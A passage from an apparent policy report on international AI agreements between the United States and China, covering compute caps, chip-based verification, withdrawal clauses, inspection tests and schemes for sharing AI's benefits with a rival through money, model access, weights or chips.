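| 200 | 100 | 75 | just over 0 |
| 400 | 200 | 175 | just over 400 |
| 800 | 400 | 375 | just over 1,600 |

At a ceiling of 200 missiles, even one hidden missile leaves the victim with less than it needs. At 800, the cheater would have to hide twice as many missiles as it is allowed to own, which inspectors would probably notice.

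Hiding a given number of chips also gives a smaller advantage when the limit is higher. If each country may use 10,000 chips for research, a rival that hides another 5,000 has 50 per cent more compute and, by the square-root rule, works 22 per cent faster. If each may use 100,000, the same 5,000 hidden chips make it only about 2.5 per cent faster.

But a country can also cheat by moving chips it owns legally from serving customers to research. A missile is always a weapon and already counts against the ceiling, whereas a chip can switch uses quickly. Raising both countries' stocks of chips makes hidden chips matter less, but it makes this diversion more dangerous because the cheater has more compute to redirect. That is why the response window in Gan's model shrinks as compute grows. If the countries also stopped adding chips, the window would stop shrinking, but they would give up the extra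 compute for customers as well as for research. Plan A avoids this loss by letting compute grow.

### Limits built into the chips

Aarne and Petrie propose adding a secure processor to AI chips that could prove what a chip has been doing or block forbidden uses. They consider two kinds of agreement. In one, the processors only report how chips are used, and states respond to violations themselves. In the other, the chips block any use that breaks agreed rules, such as a cap on training compute. All or most of the participating governments would have to sign any change to the rules. Each version would expire after perhaps three months, so that nobody could keep using an old one.

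They test whether such an agreement would last with a simple condition. A country keeps to it if

W × (1 − d) × p < 1

where W is the value of winning an AI race compared with keeping the agreement, d is the risk that a race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that the first country to defect goes on to win. With W at 1.5 and d at 10 per cent, the agreement holds as long as p is below 0.74. Aarne and Petrie think that chips could reveal a violation quickly enough to keep p well below that.

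In the model, parity helps an agreement. Two equal rivals each have about an even chance of winning, so racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.675 to each, which is below the 1 they would get from joining. A leader with an 80 per cent chance gets 1.08 from racing and would rather race, unless the risk of catastrophe (d) is higher or the follower offers concessions. If d is 20 per cent, the leader's figure falls to 0.96 and it would join.

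The result depends heavily on W. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, p has to stay below 0.56, so even a small head start from cheating would break the deal. Aarne and Petrie also treat losing to a rival as no better than catastrophe. With the original inputs, if losing were worth 0.4 instead of 0, the limit on p would fall from 0.74 to about 0.65.

They conclude that chips that only report would probably make a more stable agreement than chips that enforce the rules. If one country found a way around enforcement, it could build a long lead while its rival worked out how to unlock its own chips. With reporting alone, both could restart at once, but both would also have large amounts of unrestricted compute ready for a sudden race. Enforcement would be safer if a violation lasting only hours could be decisive, which they did not find plausible in 2025.

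States would have to trust the design, oversee the factories, and deal with existing chips that lack the processor. Aarne and Petrie think a basic version of the system could grow fairly quickly, but very high assurance would take longer.

### When to loosen the limits and how to leave

An agreement also needs rules for how it ends. Finke recommends that a cap on training compute last five years. At the start, the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions for raising the cap. These conditions would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI that escapes control. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end.

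Finke considered simpler rules. A fixed end date is easy to verify but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe, and companies that expect it to hold would spend the last months preparing to race. Letting experts decide when safety research has advanced enough would track the danger better, but governments might disagree with the experts and resent the loss of control.

A five-year term is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. The two are not directly comparable, because AI would keep improving under Finke's cap but not under Gan's pause. But compute would grow under both, so a violation would take less time each year. Gan suggests requiring inspectors to detect violations more quickly as the agreement ages, or scheduling an earlier restart. Raising the cap in steps, as Finke envisages, might also help, since a cheater gains less when the largest permitted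 training run is closer to the largest possible one.

Finke would let a party withdraw because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. He has in mind a country outside the agreement obtaining enough chips to match the leading members and starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. About seven in ten of the 86 international agreements in a study Finke cites required longer notice. The naval treaty of 1922 required two years, although a battleship also took years to build.

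If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Requiring notice does little to stop a secret breakout, because a country planning one has no reason to announce it. An open exit is less dangerous, since the other side can use the four months' notice to prepare its response.

### Evidence that would decide it

Whether parity would weaken an AI agreement depends partly on how much the follower learns from the leader. Gan inferred the 81 per cent share for diffusion from other assumptions rather than measuring it. Researchers could compare how fast Chinese models improve before and after American companies withhold their methods or block rivals from training on their models' outputs. If Chinese progress barely slowed, China would be doing more of its own research than Gan's follower does, and its response time after a leader's pause would be closer to the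 shorter windows in the table.

Governments could also test whether a few months' lead is useful by pitting a new model against defenders who have only a model six months older, in simulated network attacks or military planning exercises. If the defenders did well, equal rivals would have little to fear from a brief breakout, and the table's 12-month and 18-month rows would be the relevant ones. If the newer model usually won, even close monitoring might detect a breakout too late.

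To measure how quickly inspectors work, a government could hide a training run in one of its own data centres and time a friendly government's inspectors as they look for it. Under Gan's payoffs, inspectors who took about 11 months on average to find a run would deter even a follower with as much compute as the leader. The two countries could comfortably afford such inspections only if monitoring costs at least a third less than Gan assumed.

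## Could sharing AI's benefits take the place of equal limits?

A leader that rejects equal limits could keep a higher limit and give the follower a share of its AI's benefits. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines "benefit sharing" as any effort to speed up international access to AI's economic and social benefits. The report, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, is mainly about poorer countries but also covers sharing between rivals.

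Sharing AI's benefits is more likely to win over countries with no prospect of reaching the frontier than to persuade China to stay in second place. The benefits a leader can safely offer a rival are usually ones it can take back, so the rival has little reason to rely on them.

### What a leader could offer

| What the leader shares | How it delivers it | Can it take it back? | How the parties could measure it | What it adds to the receiver's power |
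|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Treaty payments or an international fund | Only future payments | Easily, in dollars | Indirect, since it frees other funds |
| Access to models through a service | Online, from the leader's servers | Yes, at once | By quantity of use, but quality is hard to check | Some, including material for training rival models |
| Model weights | As a file | No | By naming the model, whose value falls as newer ones appear | A lot, if the receiver has chips to run it |
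| Chips | By shipment | No, though they age | By count and type | A lot |
| Research results | By publication | No | Hardly at all | A lot, if the receiver has chips and skilled researchers |

Dennis and colleagues describe several ways to raise the money. Governments could tax AI profits and pass the revenue on as aid. Companies could adopt a "windfall clause", promising in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. An international fund could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends, so that payments grew with the industry. Money suits poor countries because they can spend it on whatever they need most, but giving it to a rival is worrying because its government could spend it on an army or on chips.

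When a developer provides access to a model as a service, the model stays on the developer's servers and users send it requests. The developer can refuse some requests, keep records and limit use. A treaty could guarantee a certain amount of use, but a developer could meet that guarantee with a weaker model. The parties would also have to define the model's quality, and they would face the same disputes over test scores as they would with a limit on capability.

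The receiver of an AI service can also train its own model on the answers. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed an international collaborative to spread access to advanced AI, but recognised that companies may restrict access to prevent imitation.

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. A country that has them can run the model without the developer's permission, retrain it and remove its safeguards. Once developers have distributed the weights, nobody can recall them.

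Chips are easy to count, but sharing them with other countries makes an agreement harder to check. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls reduce the number of governments whose cooperation inspectors need, because they concentrate compute in fewer countries. A leading country could avoid this problem by giving the receiver credit to rent chips in the leading country's own data centres. It could then adjust the amount and check what the chips were being used for.

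The value of each gift also depends on what the receiver already has. A country without chips gains little from published research, while China has the chips and researchers to use it immediately. The open publication in Plan A would therefore benefit China, the follower, far more than most other countries.

### Compensation for countries outside the club

The most developed proposals use sharing to win over countries that do not lead in AI. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) examines an arrangement called "NPT+", after the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A small club of powers would keep the most advanced AI to themselves, agree on norms for using it and compensate the countries they shut out. The excluded countries could use the club's models through a service without holding the weights.

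Emery-Xu and colleagues think great powers would accept such an arrangement more easily than limits on themselves, because it protects their position. It also needs less inspection, since tracking goods that cross borders is less intrusive than watching what happens inside a country. Cheating also matters less because, as they note, the tenth country to acquire nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first.

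They expect pressure on the arrangement from both outside and inside the club. Countries outside would lose income and protest unless the club compensated them. Companies inside would want to sell to the excluded countries, and their governments would be tempted to supply friendly countries. The pressure would grow as the danger seemed to fade. After the Cold War, for example, Western governments replaced their strict controls on exports to communist countries with a looser arrangement.

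Whether sharing AI's benefits could replace equal limits depends largely on whether countries can enjoy those benefits without having the technology itself. Nuclear suppliers could sell reactor fuel and withhold enrichment plants, although the promise of peaceful technology in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty still led to disputes. If economies come to depend on the same chips that train advanced AI, a club could not withhold them without doing great economic damage.

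Emery-Xu and colleagues add that excluded countries may need security guarantees as well as money, because money does not remove the fear of falling behind. Smaller states could give up nuclear weapons partly because a great power promised to protect them. China would not accept American protection as a substitute for its own strength, so in practice it would have to be a member of the club, and NPT+ puts few limits on members. NPT+ replaces limits with compensation for every country except the United States and China, whose race causes most of the concern.

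The same article is sceptical of verified limits on the great powers because it finds no clear case in which such limits restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The naval and missile treaties do not contradict this, because they mostly capped numbers and let the weapons improve. A compute cap would also restrict a quantity, so the historical record is less discouraging for it than for a ban on better AI.

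Other proposals make access to the technology conditional on good behaviour. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) would let countries import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a related scheme in which certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The post *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the US government could offer money, or monitored access to private models, to win agreements that serve its own interests.

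Dennis and colleagues see a danger of coercion in sharing benefits. A leader could put new controls on technology that would have spread through ordinary trade, then present their removal as a benefit. The two sides would disagree about whether the receiver had been given something new or had only got back what it already had.

The MIRI draft also reserves its benefits for coalition members. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, which would let members use shared infrastructure for more purposes with fewer inspections. The draft doesn't require the leader to pay the follower, because both would have the same cap.

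### Paying the follower to accept a smaller cap

Suppose an agreement lets the leader run 60 units of compute and the follower 20. Each unit earns its owner 1 a year, and each country gains another 40 a year by avoiding a race. The leader then gains 100 a year and the follower 60. Under Grieco's formula, a follower that gives the gap of 40 a weight of 2 values the deal at 60 − 2 × 40 = −20, so it refuses.

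The leader can change that answer by paying the follower each year:

| Yearly payment | Leader's gain | Follower's gain | Follower's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | −20 |
| 4 | 96 | 64 | 0 |
| 10 | 90 | 70 | 30 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Any payment above 4 is enough for the follower to join the agreement. The leader keeps three times as much compute as the follower and gives up as little as 4 per cent of its gain.

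This calculation treats compute only as a source of income, but the follower may also fear what the leader can do with the extra 40 units. If that fear lowers the follower's score by 1 for each unit of difference, the score falls by 40 and the payment the follower needs rises from 4 to 12. If AI then improves until each unit of difference lowers the score by 3, or 120 in total, the follower would need 60 a year. That would leave the leader with 40 and the follower with 120, and a leader that also counts gaps double would pay no more than 36. No payment would satisfy both unless the leader put a high value on the compute lead itself.

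Money can compensate a follower for lost income, but it may not offset a growing military danger. The same gap in compute could become more frightening each year even if both sides kept to their limits.

If the leader pays in chips, the agreement fails for a different reason. Suppose it sends the follower 10 units of compute a year, and the follower may run them in addition to its 20. The follower spends a money payment once, but the chips keep working and the next shipment adds to them. By the square-root rule in Gan's model, the follower's research speeds up as follows:

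| Years of payment | Leader's compute | Follower's compute | Follower's research speed compared with the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20 | 58% |
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 71% |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 82% |
| 3 | 60 | 50 | 91% |
| 4 | 60 | 60 | 100% |

After four years the leader has paid 40 units to keep a lead in compute that it no longer has. It would have done better to accept a common ceiling of 60 at the start and let the follower buy its own chips. If the new chips had to fit under the follower's cap of 20, the leader would keep its lead, but the follower could use the chips only to replace old ones.

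Paying the follower in money does not avoid the problem if it can spend the money on chips. The cap has to cover every chip the follower holds, however it got them, and inspectors have to be able to count them.

For meeting basic needs, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh see advantages in sharing technology instead of money, because aid often comes with conditions and distortions. Between rivals, the leader prefers to share money, because technology is harder to keep out of the other side's army or research programme.

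Sharing benefits can also make the follower more or less inclined to race. Dennis and colleagues use models of AI competition to explain that sharing can reduce racing by making it less bad to lose, but that sharing technology can increase racing by giving the weaker side a better chance of winning. Suppose winning a race is worth 100 to the follower, losing is worth nothing, and second place under an agreement is worth 30. If the follower has a 20 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth 20, so it accepts the agreement. If a gift of chips or research raises that chance to 40 per cent, racing is worth 40, so it leaves the agreement.

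### Older models for a follower that stops

The United States and China could also agree that China will stop training frontier models while American companies continue within safety limits. Chinese inspectors would check that the companies kept to those limits, and China would receive older American models or part of the income from new ones. Under most proposals for unequal limits, the leader inspects the follower, but here the leader would have to open its data centres too.

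How old the shared models could be depends on how far behind China is. If China kept developing its own models about seven months behind the American frontier, a twelve-month-old American model would be worse than China's own. If China stopped developing models and American companies kept their pace, the twelve-month-old American models would overtake China's after five months and keep improving.

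China would then depend on a rival for its best AI. It would have stopped its own research while the other side continued, so each valuable new model would give it a reason both to keep the agreement and to fear losing it. If American companies stopped as well, China would match them in models within twelve months, because by then it would have everything they had made.

Scher and Thiergart's methods for checking which model a developer uses could work in this direction too, with the same weaknesses. Their report does not cover benefit-sharing, but they note that the United States may not need an international agreement in the short term if strict export controls and strong model-weight security preserve its lead. A government that believes this will see little reason to admit Chinese inspectors or give away older models.

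### Why a follower would doubt the payments

A follower that accepts a smaller cap gives up progress now in return for payments later. By the time it has a complaint, the leader may be too far ahead for the complaint to matter. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could replace anarchy between states with a hierarchy. Whatever such a state had promised, others would receive only what its government chose to pay. Rendall and colleagues also mention that advanced AI might help countries make binding commitments, but the follower has to decide whether to accept the smaller cap before it knows whether that will work.

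The best time to negotiate how to share AI's benefits may be before anyone knows who will win. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a state or company unsure of its place in a race will prefer rules that protect the losers, and that its interest in such rules fades as it grows confident of winning. That time may have passed for the United States and China, since Washington expects to stay ahead.

The record of international aid gives a follower reason to doubt promises to share AI's benefits. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, but Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 OECD members exceeded that target in 2023. Companies have also revised such promises. OpenAI originally capped investors' profits and promised any excess to a non-profit organisation. It removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025, though the non-profit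 received about a quarter of the company's shares.

That exchange suggests that holding an asset is safer than relying on a promise of future profits. The leader could deposit money or shares that the follower would receive if payments stopped. In the numerical example, a deposit of 30 would cover three years of payments at 10 a year, perhaps long enough for the follower to rebuild a research programme it had halted. The deposit would do little to restrain a leader about to gain a decisive advantage, because that advantage would be worth far more than 30.

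The follower would also have to trust whoever held the deposit. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, most of them held in Europe. They had good reasons, but China would expect Washington to have influence over an account in a country allied with the United States.

Delivering the benefits in stages limits how much either side can lose at once. The leader could provide a month of model access or rented compute for each month inspectors confirmed that the follower had kept to its limit. If the leader stopped, the follower would lose one month's benefit and could resume its research. This works only if the follower has kept its research teams and chips ready and the leader has not moved too far ahead. The follower's protection is its ability to restart, so the leader has to accept that the follower could also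 use that ability to break the agreement.

Under reciprocal controls, the follower also has something to withhold. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In October 2025 it announced much wider controls on their export, soon after the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its lists. Within weeks each government suspended its new measure for a year. The episode shows that two powers can trade restraint on exports, since either could restore its controls if the other did. It is weaker evidence that an AI agreement could last decades, because each side is trying to depend less on the other.

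### Chips and models as bargaining goods

American chip policy towards China changed four times in the nineteen months from April 2025, which shows how uncertain a promise of chips would be. In April 2025 Washington began to require licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits on sales to China. In August it agreed to grant them in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. President Trump said in December that he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25 per cent share, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. In November 2026 the department tightened its limits on advanced chips again.

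The January rule also included a fixed ratio. Nvidia could ship China no more than half the volume of a chip that it had sold to American customers. Applied to every chip, such a limit would have let China add compute at up to half the American rate, far more generous than its present share of compute. But the rule covered only chips already behind Nvidia's best, and the payment went from the follower to the leader, the reverse of benefit-sharing.

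China still ordered few H200s, probably in part because it distrusted American supply. But Beijing also wanted to protect demand for its own chipmakers, so we can't tell from the low orders how much the distrust mattered. Either motive makes chips a weaker incentive, because a government trying to end its dependence on American chips will not give up much to get more of them.

Access to American models could be a stronger inducement, because China officially has so little of it. Dennis and colleagues found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were all unavailable there in January 2025. That September, Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere more than half owned by firms from countries such as China.

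Chinese developers have nevertheless gained access. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three of them of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and training their own models on the results. Anthropic has an interest in stricter controls, but the accusation is consistent with the Institute for Progress's view that such copying helps Chinese companies keep up. A treaty that opened access would have to cap how much each user could extract, and a tighter cap would make the access less useful to the follower.

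Private companies also own these models, and Anthropic changed its rules without a treaty or a new law. If Washington promised access, it would have to require companies to serve customers in a rival country, and Congress or a later president could end that requirement. Beijing could instead ask for model weights, which it could keep whatever Washington did next. But if China broke its own limit, Washington could not stop it from using or improving them.
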